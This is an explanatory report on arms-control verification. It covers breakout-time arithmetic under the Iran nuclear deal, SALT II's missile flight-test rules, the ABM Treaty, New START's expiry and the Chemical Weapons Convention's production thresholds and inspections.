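If an IR-1 does about 0.9 SWU a year, 5,060 of them do about 4,550 SWU a year. The table shows how long they would take to produce one significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90% from different starting materials.

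| Starting material | Uranium needed | Separative work | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 14 months |
| 3.67% | 840 kg | 1,460 SWU | 4 months |
| 20% | 130 kg | 430 SWU | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 5 days |

(The waste contains 0.3% uranium-235 in the first row, 0.7% in the next two and 20% in the last. Richer waste saves work but uses more feed.)

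Enriching uranium to 3.67% takes almost three-quarters of the work needed to reach weapons grade, because most of the effort goes into removing most of the uranium-238 at the start. The deal therefore had to cap even reactor-grade stocks. With 203 kg of 3.67% uranium and unlimited natural uranium, Iran would have needed about 4,420 SWU to produce one significant quantity, or just under 12 months with its permitted machines. The Obama administration likewise said the deal would keep breakout time at a year or more.

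Each cap depended on the others. If Iran had kept to 5,060 centrifuges but held 840 kg of 3.67% uranium, about four times the cap, the time it needed to produce enough uranium for a bomb would have fallen to four months. The time would also have fallen to about four months if Iran had respected the stockpile cap but run 16,000 IR-1s, roughly the number of centrifuges installed at Natanz before the deal, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. With 203 kg of uranium enriched to 20% and the permitted number of centrifuges, Iran would have needed about five weeks.

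The one-year estimate depends on uncertain inputs. If an IR-1 does 0.7 SWU a year, breakout takes 15 months, and if it does 1.0, breakout takes ten and a half months. The choice of 25 kg as the amount needed for a bomb matters far more. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the value for highly enriched uranium should be about an eighth as large. On that figure, the permitted stock alone would have held enough uranium for a bomb, and the permitted centrifuges could have enriched it in about two weeks. A bomb with so little uranium needs a more skilful design, which a state building its first weapon may not have. The one-year estimate is most useful for comparing different sets of caps, and it leaves out the time needed to turn the material into a weapon.

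### A speed limit on centrifuge research

Breakout time also depends on the output of each centrifuge. A plant whose centrifuges have five times the output of an IR-1 needs a fifth as many to do the same work, and a smaller plant is easier to hide. A cap on the number of centrifuges alone would have allowed more enrichment as designs improved, so the negotiators also restricted the designs Iran could use for production and slowed research on better ones.

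The main text of the deal, in USIP's *The Final Deal*, provides for certain limits on research in the first eight years and then "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace". The annex specifies the numbers and dates for this evolution.

| From | What Iran could do |
|---|---|
| January 2016 | Test the IR-4 in cascades of up to 10, the IR-5 one machine at a time, and the IR-6 and IR-8 singly and in small to intermediate cascades |
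| January 2024 | Build up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, without rotors |
| July 2024 | Test up to 30 IR-6s and 30 IR-8s |
| January 2026 | Build complete machines at the same rate, and start preparing a hall at Natanz for the IR-8 |

The centrifuge schedule was an unusually direct speed limit on research. It set out which designs could advance, how many machines Iran could test together, and when each step could begin, whereas the cap on nuclear yield restricted the size of an experiment. For ten years Iran could test only certain listed types of centrifuge with uranium. It could spin other listed types without uranium, one or two at a time. After separating the gas in its IR-6 and IR-8 cascades, Iran had to recombine the enriched and depleted streams through welded pipes, so that engineers could learn how well a cascade performed without adding to the stockpile.

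The number of centrifuges under test is a proxy for research progress. It probably tracks progress on reliability quite well, because some faults appear only when many machines run together for months. It tracks design work less well, because Iran could develop new types through computer modelling, including at universities, and needed approval from the Joint Commission, the parties' supervisory body, only to build a prototype for mechanical testing.

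### How inspectors checked the limits

The IAEA could measure purity continuously. A detector on a pipe counts gamma rays from uranium-235, and the enrichment level is calculated from that count and the amount of gas in the pipe, which is determined from its pressure and temperature. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces inside a plant and send the dust to a laboratory. A few particles may reveal that the plant once enriched above its declared level, even after its operators have removed the product.

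Inspectors checked the number of centrifuges mostly by counting them. Iran put its surplus machines into storage at Natanz, where the IAEA monitored them with seals and other surveillance equipment. Iran could take them out only to replace broken ones. Electronic seals transmitted their status to inspectors on site, and inspectors could visit Natanz every day if they asked.

To check the stockpile, inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they weigh and sample. A gap may mean that somebody has removed material, or it may be measurement error. If inspectors can measure a stock to within 0.2%, the error for the permitted 203 kg is up to 0.4 kg of uranium, which is negligible. For 9,000 kg it is up to 18 kg, though at 3.67% purity that is still far too little for a bomb.

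These checks worked only at places Iran had declared. To build a secret plant, Iran would have needed unrecorded uranium and unrecorded centrifuges, so the IAEA also monitored the supply of both. The deal let the IAEA follow uranium ore concentrate from mines and imports to the conversion plant for 25 years. It also let the agency count and number the rotor tubes and bellows used in centrifuges, and watch the machines that made them, for 20 years. The supply checks were indirect, but Iran would have had to evade several of them to cheat.

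If inspectors suspected an undeclared site, they could ask to visit. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to settle the matter. If they failed, the Joint Commission had up to seven days to decide, by a vote of at least five of its eight members if necessary, and Iran then had three days to comply. Iran could have moved equipment in those 24 days, although uranium dust is hard to remove completely. The delay mattered more for work without uranium, such as spinning an empty centrifuge, because it leaves no uranium dust.

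Annex I also stated that requests for access must not aim to interfere with Iranian military activities, and called on the IAEA to protect industrial secrets. These terms were a compromise over the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors may learn too much. Inspectors could confirm that Iran had tested only ten machines, but they could not measure or reverse what its engineers had learned.

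### The argument over expiry dates

Critics' main technical objection was that the deal delayed a larger Iranian programme without preventing one. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, pointed out that Iran could start building IR-6s and IR-8s in year eight, and argued that this would give Iran a "surge capacity" of advanced centrifuges as soon as the initial period ended.

The text only partly supports this, because the machines built in years nine and ten would have had no rotors and so could not have enriched uranium. But the longer trend supports the critics. Building at the maximum rates, Iran could have had 2,800 advanced machines by the end of year 15. If it had fitted them all with rotors and run them, and if each enriched as much as five IR-1s, breakout time would have fallen to about four months even with the purity and stockpile caps in force. After year 15, those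 caps would have ended too.

Defenders stressed what the deal removed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that supported the deal, credits it with eliminating 98% of Iran's uranium stockpile, removing more than 13,000 centrifuges, ending enrichment at Fordow and destroying the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium. Some duties would also have outlasted the caps, including the monitoring of ore and rotor tubes. The ban on using computers to simulate nuclear explosives had no expiry date.

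This reply leaves the problem of the later years unsolved. The caps gave the parties time, and the value of that time depended on whether they used it to agree on what would follow. The United States left the deal in 2018, before the first research restrictions had loosened, so Iran's behavior under looser restrictions was never tested.

### From the American withdrawal to the strikes

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began to exceed the caps in July 2019, starting with the limits on stockpile and purity, and later abandoned the limits on centrifuge numbers and research. In 2021 it began enriching to 20% and then to 60%, and ended the additional access that inspectors had under the deal.

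By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The total was about 45 times the 2015 stockpile cap. The highly enriched uranium was enriched to up to 60%, and at 60% it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

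Once a state has a stock of 60% uranium, the number of declared centrifuges matters much less. The 2015 plan divided the 5,060 IR-1s into 30 cascades of about 169 machines each. Starting from 3.67% uranium, one such cascade would take almost ten years to produce a significant quantity at 90%. Starting from 60%, it would take about five months, and a cascade of machines five times as productive would take one month. A state could therefore get around a limit on declared centrifuges by hiding a single cascade. The most important cap is then the one on the stock of 60% uranium, and inspectors have to know where the material is.

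They lost that knowledge in June 2025. On the 12th, the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its inspection duties by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month.

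The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian, describes what happened next. In September 2025 the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections, but Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its 20% and 60% uranium, but Iran refused to let inspectors check. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a wider war.

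By November 2026 the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material out of weapons work, but this does not show that Iran diverted any. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stock remained near Isfahan. Traffic at a tunnel entrance could mean that uranium is being moved, but it could also come from repairs or guard duty. As for undeclared material, the agency still does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

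Iran argues that it cannot admit inspectors normally while under threat of attack, and accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The Business Times notes that military action twice followed IAEA findings. The United States has since offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran says could tempt inspectors to spy. The timing of the strikes does not show that inspections helped anyone choose targets, and Iran had obstructed inspectors long before the strikes. But the pattern worsens Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because Iran has more to fear from openness each time an attack follows inspections, while the missing stock makes inspections more necessary.

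### The moratorium proposals of 2026

The war shifted the negotiations from caps on enrichment to a complete pause. At talks in Islamabad in April, the United States asked for a 20-year suspension and Iran offered up to five years, according to TRT World's *Iran offers 5 year enrichment freeze as US pushes for 20*. Trump rejected Iran's offer. The Russian news site Mail.ru reports that Iran had made a similar offer in Geneva in February, before the war.

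A moratorium would be easier to define than the 2015 limits, but it would not remove the material Iran already has. The United States wanted the highly enriched uranium out of the country. Iran offered to dilute it and keep it instead. American officials distrusted this offer because, as Mint's *What Iran offered to do with its nuclear programme?* explains, Iran could enrich the diluted uranium again.

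If Iran diluted 440.9 kg of 60% uranium to 3.67% with natural uranium, it would have about 8,800 kg. This would still be enough for ten significant quantities at 90%, but each would require about 1,460 separative work units (SWU) instead of 62, more than twenty times as much. A small hidden cascade would then be almost useless for making a bomb. Dilution would do less to stop a state that could secretly run thousands of centrifuges, or one that expelled the inspectors and used its declared plants.

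On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that envisaged a final agreement on the enriched uranium stock, which could include diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. A few days earlier, Latin Times' *U.S. and Iran Reportedly Weigh Memorandum That Would Freeze Enrichment* (2026) had described a framework that would halt enrichment for 15 to 20 years and dismantle nuclear facilities. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) attributes the collapse to the dispute over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, so it is poor evidence about whether the nuclear terms could have worked. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

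In early November, some media reported a plan by Qatar and Pakistan, the main mediators, to cap Iran's enrichment at 3.67%, the same level as in 2015. Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, quotes Iran's foreign ministry denying that it had discussed any nuclear details. According to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*, the United States still wanted written guarantees later that month that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was willing to discuss its uranium enriched to 60% but not to send it abroad.

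On 1 December 2026, Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement, the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The same day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he still saw room for a compromise that would allow Iran limited enrichment and restore free passage for ships through the strait, according to Albeu's *Guterres calls US attack on Iran a mistake*. Qatar was still passing messages between the US and Iranian governments. Iran had let inspectors into its Bushehr power station in September and October, but not into any of the bombed sites.

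## Missiles and missile defences: limits written in terms of flight tests

Engineers design missiles indoors, where satellites cannot see the work and rival governments can rarely enter. But a military will not rely on a missile that has never flown, because no ground test fully reproduces a flight in which engines, guidance and warheads must work together at several kilometres a second. Long flights are hard to hide, since radars can track the missile and receivers can pick up its radio signals. So when the United States and the Soviet Union tried to slow each other's missile development in the 1970s, they limited what each could do in flight tests and did not restrict design work.

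### The 5% rule in SALT II

The strategic arms agreement of June 1979, known as SALT II, capped each country's long-range missile launchers and bombers at 2,400, falling to 2,250. The text, published by The American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, also barred both sides from flight-testing or deploying new types of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 km. As an exception, each side could test and deploy one new type in the lighter of two weight classes.

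The Carter administration first proposed banning all new types of missile, according to The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), but the Soviet Union refused. Each side got one exception, which let the Americans go ahead with their planned MX missile and the Soviets with one of their own. Ralph Earle, who led the American delegation at the end of the talks, later called the restriction only "a gesture" towards the limits on quality his government had wanted.

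The negotiators then defined a "new" type of missile by comparison with those that had flown by 1 May 1979. A missile counted as new if it had a different number of stages or a different type of propellant (liquid or solid), or if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%. Throw-weight is the combined mass of the re-entry vehicles that carry the warheads, the mechanism that releases them, and any decoys. The 5% limit applied to decreases as well as increases, but each side could lighten an existing missile by fitting fewer warheads without making it a new type.

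The fixed date kept increases from compounding. If each modified missile had become the baseline for the next, five successive increases of 5% would have added 28%. The one permitted new type had no baseline yet, so the negotiators based it on the flight tests. Designers could change the missile's size and weight during the early launches. The values at the twenty-fifth launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, then became the baseline for the 5% rule. Over the twelve launches up to that point, no measurement could vary by more than 10% from one launch to another.

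The negotiators also used flight tests to limit warheads. They capped the number on each existing type of ICBM at the most it had carried in a test, which was seven for the American Minuteman III and ten for the Soviet SS-18. Each manoeuvre to release a warhead counted towards the cap, even if no warhead was released, so that neither side could rehearse with an empty missile.

These rules still left plenty of room to improve missiles. Accuracy was not among the four measurements, so engineers could fit better guidance to an old missile without it counting as a new type. A missile 5% longer and 5% wider has 16% more volume, although the cap on launch-weight restricted what designers could put in it. The one-new-type rule also applied only to ICBMs, so each side could shift development to submarine-launched missiles and build several new types, within limits on weight and warheads.

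### Telemetry and encryption

Satellite photographs can show a missile's length and width, but the other side has to work out its weight from its flight. During a test, a missile radios performance data (telemetry) to the ground, usually over 40 to 60 channels. Each superpower listened to the other's telemetry.

An invented example shows how an analyst can calculate throw-weight from telemetry. Suppose the last stage pushes with a force of 60,000 newtons and, just before its fuel runs out, an onboard instrument records an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared. Force divided by acceleration gives a mass of 1,500 kg. If the empty stage weighs 500 kg, the throw-weight is 1,000 kg. An analyst who overestimates the force by 5% gets a total of 1,575 kg and a throw-weight of 1,075 kg. This 7.5% error is larger than the difference the treaty allowed.

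A country can block such estimates by encrypting its telemetry, and the Soviet Union had encoded some channels since the mid-1970s. To protect their listening methods, American governments for several years forbade their negotiators to mention telemetry, until a Soviet negotiator brought it up. The two sides eventually agreed that each could encrypt its data except where this "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

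Accounts differ on why the two superpowers settled for a partial ban on encryption. The Washington Post reports that American negotiators thought the Soviets would never accept a full one. *SALT Shakers*, a 1980s press article in the CIA's archive, says both sides wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and that a more specific clause would have forced the United States to disclose what it could intercept. Both explanations may be true. The ban set no numerical limit, and American officials conceded that deciding when encryption went too far was a "judgment call".

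### Was the SS-25 a new missile?

In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a missile with several warheads, and declared the missile its one permitted new type. Early in 1983 it began testing a single-warhead missile, which the Americans called the SS-25. The Soviet government described the SS-25 as a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s.

The United States replied that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50% greater than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference. *Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will*, a 1985 press article in the CIA's files, gives a wider gap. It reports that the administration believed the SS-13 carried only half as much as the SS-25. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, said the Americans had underestimated the SS-13 and overestimated the SS-25. His government would not disclose either missile's specifications, so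 the only Soviet figure was an implied difference of 5% or less.

The Soviet position could be right only if the American ratio of 1.5 was too high by a factor of at least 1.43. This would be the case if, for example, the estimate for the SS-13 was 16% too low and the estimate for the SS-25 was 20% too high.

The Reagan administration also accused the Soviet Union of hiding the data, which put it in an awkward position. *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts* (Gertz, 1985) described a secret 1984 report which found that encoding had prevented the United States from identifying the characteristics of new and modernised missiles. Officials said the encoding was heaviest on the SS-25. The two charges are compatible if the difference was large enough to detect in poor data. If each throw-weight estimate had a standard error of 10%, the ratio of two estimates would have a standard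 error of about 14%. A 50% excess would then be about two and a half standard errors beyond the limit, but the same data could not have settled a dispute over a 10% difference.

Later Soviet figures support the American side. In the data exchange for START I, the 1991 strategic arms treaty, the Soviet Union declared throw-weights of 600 kg for the SS-13 and 1,000 kg for the SS-25, which is 67% more. START I had its own rules for measuring throw-weight, so the comparison is not exact, but the difference is far greater than 5%.

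By then SALT II was long defunct. The US Senate never ratified it, but the US and Soviet governments each said they would not undercut it as long as the other did the same. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires* reported that the Reagan administration would keep to the treaty after it expired on 31 December 1985. A presidential directive from that month, published by the Federation of American Scientists as *NSDD 202*, argued that breaches with little military significance on their own could become significant together.

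In May 1986 Reagan decided to exceed SALT II's numerical limits, citing Soviet violations. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, said the Soviet Union had deployed 72 SS-25 missiles and that each one violated the treaty. A Soviet spokesman, Vladimir Lomeiko, denied that any deployment had breached it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*.

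It is less clear that the violations caused the collapse. The United States was working on its own second new missile, the Midgetman, which would have raised the same problem once it flew. Earle also thought the Soviets had stepped up their encryption around 1981 because the Americans had made clear they would not ratify. If he was right, the treaty's weak legal status helped cause one of the violations Reagan later cited against it.

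### How START I set a baseline

SALT II included an agreed count of each side's launchers but no agreed weights for existing missiles, so checking the 5% rule meant comparing one American estimate with another. The negotiators of START I addressed this by having the two sides exchange data, much as the negotiators of the nuclear test treaty had done for past explosions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* says the data, current as of 1 September 1990, included throw-weights. A related summary from the Federation (1991) adds that inspectors would make baseline visits to help verify the data.

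Even then, negotiators settled the definition of a new type last. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, the arms negotiator Edward Rowny recalls that Bush and Gorbachev resolved it over lunch in London in July 1991. Throw-weight could grow by 21% before a missile counted as new. This wider margin makes a false accusation less likely, because an error of 10% is now smaller than the tolerance. It also lets designers add a fifth to a missile's payload without making it a new type. Any percentage rule has this trade-off, and designers who want to avoid the limit have good reason to aim just inside it.

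### The ABM Treaty's line between research and testing

Missile defences can worsen an arms race, because a country that fears its missiles will not get through may build more. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, each country could defend two sites at least 1,300 km apart, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. The two countries later reduced the limit to one site each.

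The treaty also banned the development, testing and deployment of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. It did not restrict laboratory research, because neither side could monitor the other's laboratories from outside. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development began when work moved from the laboratory to field tests of a prototype.

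This line came under pressure after March 1983, when Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences that included lasers and other weapons in space. In October 1985 his administration announced a new "broad" reading of the ban on space-based development and testing, under which it covered only the technologies of 1972, which were interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The United States could therefore test a laser in space, but not deploy one without further discussion with the Soviet Union. Under the traditional "narrow" reading, the ban covered any technology that did the same job.

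Supporters of the broad reading relied on two passages. The treaty defined a defensive system as "currently consisting of" the three older components, and under an attached statement, the parties would discuss specific limits on systems based on "other physical principles" if such systems appeared. Supporters argued that there would be nothing to discuss if the treaty already banned these systems. Defenders of the narrow reading replied that the treaty defined a system by its purpose and that the components listed after "currently" were only examples. They said the attached statement concerned only fixed, land-based defences, which the treaty partly allowed. They also pointed out that the Senate had approved the treaty on the narrow reading.

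The narrow reading fits Smith's testimony better and makes the limit easier to check. A state that has tested a weapon in space can deploy it much sooner than one that has only studied it, so a ban on deployment alone gives the other side less warning. Reagan's administration maintained that the broad reading was legally justified but kept its programme within the narrow one. Senator Sam Nunn and others in Congress opposed any change, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading.

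### Separating short-range from long-range defences in 1997

The ABM Treaty applied only to defences against strategic, or long-range, missiles. By the 1990s the United States was developing defences against shorter-range ones, and Russia feared that these defences could also stop its strategic missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. In September 1997 the two countries signed agreements that separated the two kinds of defence by speed and range.

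| | Interceptors up to 3 km/s | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| **Targets in tests** | No faster than 5 km/s and no longer in range than 3,500 km | The same limits |
| **Basing in space** | Not possible under the definition | Banned |
| **Compliance with the ABM Treaty** | Accepted if tests keep to the target limits | Each country judges its own systems |

The two target limits are closely related. Ignoring air resistance, the lowest launch speed that carries a warhead a distance d around the Earth is

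v = 11.2 × √[s/(1 + s)] km/s, with s = sin(d/2R)

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and the angle is in radians. A range of 3,500 km needs about 5.2 km/s, and 10,000 km needs about 7.2. A defence that has practised only on 5 km/s targets has therefore never faced anything as fast as an intercontinental warhead. Interceptor speed matters because it determines how large an area one site can defend. In five minutes, an interceptor travels at most 900 km at 3 km/s but 1,650 km at 5.5 km/s.

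The drafters anticipated some ways to evade the limits. Under the terms published by the Federation of American Scientists (1997), the parties measure speed relative to the Earth and treat every space-based interceptor as faster than 3 km/s. An interceptor in orbit already moves much faster than that, and these rules prevent its owner from counting only the speed its engine adds. A missile tested even once against a ballistic target counts as an interceptor in all its launches.

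Other gaps remained. Interceptors with speeds of 2.9 and 3.1 km/s differ little in capability, but the slower one was lawful if its tests kept to the target limits, while the faster one's owner had to judge for itself whether it complied. There was no firm upper limit above 3 km/s. According to the joint statement in GovInfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had said at Helsinki in March 1997 only that neither side had plans for land-based or air-based interceptors faster than 5.5 km/s, or sea-based ones faster than 4.5 km/s. A defence might also work against targets faster than any used in its tests, especially if computer simulation could substitute for the missing tests.

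The agreements never entered into force, so nobody learned how well these limits would have worked. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002. President George W. Bush had argued that it prevented the country from developing defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. He objected to the restraint itself, so more accurate measurement would not have saved the treaty.

### After New START

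New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers until it expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts how the checks ended before the limits did. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, though his government said it would respect the caps.

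Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not accept the offer. He wanted a new treaty that included China, but China refused to join. The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said that American and Russian negotiators had agreed that talks needed to start soon. But its spokesman ruled out an informal extension, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Six months later, a source told Chernenko that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals.

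The Shenzhen summit in November produced no new limits, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual condition for negotiating, that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. This may be a change in China's position. Trump said that morning that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, and that giving them up would be hard for him.

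## Toxic chemicals: production thresholds in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Several chemicals that armies have used as weapons also have large civilian markets. Manufacturers make plastics with phosgene, for example, which armies used as a choking gas in the First World War. Banning every chemical that can harm people would close much of the chemical industry, and a fixed list of banned weapons would miss any new one. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore prohibits chemical weapons according to their purpose, without setting a numerical threshold. It also lists particular chemicals and sets the quantities at which states must declare factories and admit inspectors.

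The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss becomes first woman to head chemical weapons body*, 193 states belong to the Convention. North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan have not signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

### A ban without a number

The *Chemical Weapons Convention* counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors (ingredients) as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on toxicity; and law enforcement. The types and quantities must also fit the purpose, so a state breaches the treaty if it holds far more of a chemical than its stated use requires.

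The Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so the same chemical can be lawful in a plastics factory and unlawful in an arsenal. The ban also covers chemicals not yet invented, so it does not go out of date as a fixed list would. Instruments cannot measure purpose, but the Convention also sets quantities that inspectors can verify. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar ban but no inspectors.

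These quantities mostly concern production. The treaty bans developing chemical weapons as well as making them, but inspectors have no way to measure what a chemist has learned.

### The three schedules and their thresholds

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. According to the UK government's guidance for factories (2016), the order roughly follows how much commercial use a chemical has and how relevant it is to chemical warfare.

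Schedule 1 contains chemicals with a high potential for use as weapons and little or no peaceful use, including nerve agents and mustard gas. Because hardly any company needs them, negotiators could cap the amounts without harming trade. The limits appear in Part VI of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

| Who may hold or make Schedule 1 chemicals | Limit | Declaration and inspection |
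|---|---|---|
| A whole country, for all permitted purposes | 1 tonne at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in any year | Through the facilities below |
| One main "small-scale facility" | Within the national tonne | Yes |
| One further facility, for protective work | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities, for research, medicine or drugs | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Yes |
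| Laboratories, for research, medicine or drugs | Less than 100 g a year each | None |

One tonne is enough for a state to test gas masks and detectors, but it is tiny compared with a military arsenal. Member states declared stockpiles totalling more than 72,000 tonnes. The treaty also limits the reaction vessels at the main facility. Each may hold at most 100 litres, and those larger than five litres may hold at most 500 litres in total. An inspector can check a vessel's size in minutes but has to trust records to check a year's output.

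A company may make any amount of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical for a peaceful purpose, but above a certain quantity its government must declare the site, and above a higher one the OPCW may inspect it. The Schedule 2 thresholds come from Part VII of FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

| Chemicals | A state must declare a site above | The OPCW may inspect above |
|---|---|---|
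| Schedule 2: one specially marked toxic chemical | 1 kg a year | 10 kg a year |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| An unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| All unlisted organic chemicals made at a site | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

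Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities, so low thresholds apply to few ordinary businesses. One Schedule 2 chemical, which is specially marked in the list, is an incapacitating agent. Industry may make Schedule 3 chemicals on a very large scale, so a threshold of a few kilograms would cover many more factories than inspectors could visit. NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, notes that inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds, but for Schedule 3 the ratio is less than seven.

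For unlisted chemicals, the concern is the plants that make them. Plants that make complex organic chemicals can often switch products, which makes them relevant to the Convention, according to the UK guidance. The threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine because many chemical weapons contain these elements. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

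For Schedule 2, producing, processing and consuming a chemical all count towards the threshold, but for Schedule 3 only production does. A factory that buys and uses up thousands of tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical therefore has nothing to declare for that schedule.

### One factory's inspection

Suppose a factory buys a Schedule 2 precursor and turns it into a flame retardant. It used about 41 tonnes last year, which is above the declaration threshold of one tonne, so its government must make a declaration to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. The declaration gives the site's address, the plant's main activities and capacity, and the amounts it produced, consumed, imported and exported. The government must also submit a forecast at least 60 days before each new year.

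Because the factory used more than ten tonnes, it receives a first inspection within a year of its first declaration. The inspectors decide how often to return based on how toxic the chemicals are, how much the site stores, how much it could produce, and how easily it could be converted to making weapons. The OPCW schedules later inspections so that the factory cannot predict them, with at most two visits a year.

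The inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and stay for up to 96 hours. They can follow the precursor from the delivery area through the pipes to the reaction vessels, look at the vessels from outside, and examine storage and waste. They also read the factory's records and calculate a mass balance, which compares what came in with what went out.

A factory began the year with 3 tonnes of precursor, received 42 and ended with 4, so it should have used 41. It made 48 tonnes of flame retardant, and its recipe needs 0.84 tonnes of precursor per tonne of product. That accounts for 40.3 tonnes and leaves 0.7 unexplained. If weighing errors, spills and variation in the reaction make the balance uncertain by 2%, or 0.8 tonnes, the gap is not evidence that any precursor was diverted. At a factory using 500 tonnes, the same 2% would be 10 tonnes. Uranium is easier to account for, because it remains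 uranium at every stage of enrichment.

Inspectors take samples to look for scheduled chemicals that a factory did not declare. A Schedule 1 chemical in a flame-retardant plant would be suspicious in almost any amount, as fresh fission products would be at a former nuclear test site. As a second check, exporting and importing countries both report their trade in scheduled chemicals, and the two figures should match. The OPCW's declarations handbook (2022) includes advice on resolving discrepancies.

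Factories that make Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals face lighter inspections. The OPCW selects these sites at random, weighted by geography and what it knows about each site. Inspectors give 120 hours' notice, stay for at most 24 hours, and see records only if the host agrees. States report Schedule 3 production in ranges. One range is 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so a factory could raise its output from 2,000 to 9,000 tonnes without changing its declaration.

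The treaty also limits the number of these lighter inspections a country can receive each year to three plus 5% of its declared sites, with a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites can receive eight. In a country with 1,000 sites, 20 inspections a year would reach each site once every 50 years on average. If every site had the same chance of selection each year, a given site would have an 82% chance of going ten years without an inspection.

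### The chemical industry's part in the rules

Industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators during the 1980s, and industry representatives publicly backed a ban on chemical weapons at a conference in Canberra in 1989. Companies also opened working plants for trial inspections, which helped negotiators learn what inspectors needed to see. They cooperated even though they had good reason to oppose inspections, since a visitor might learn a recipe or a customer's name.

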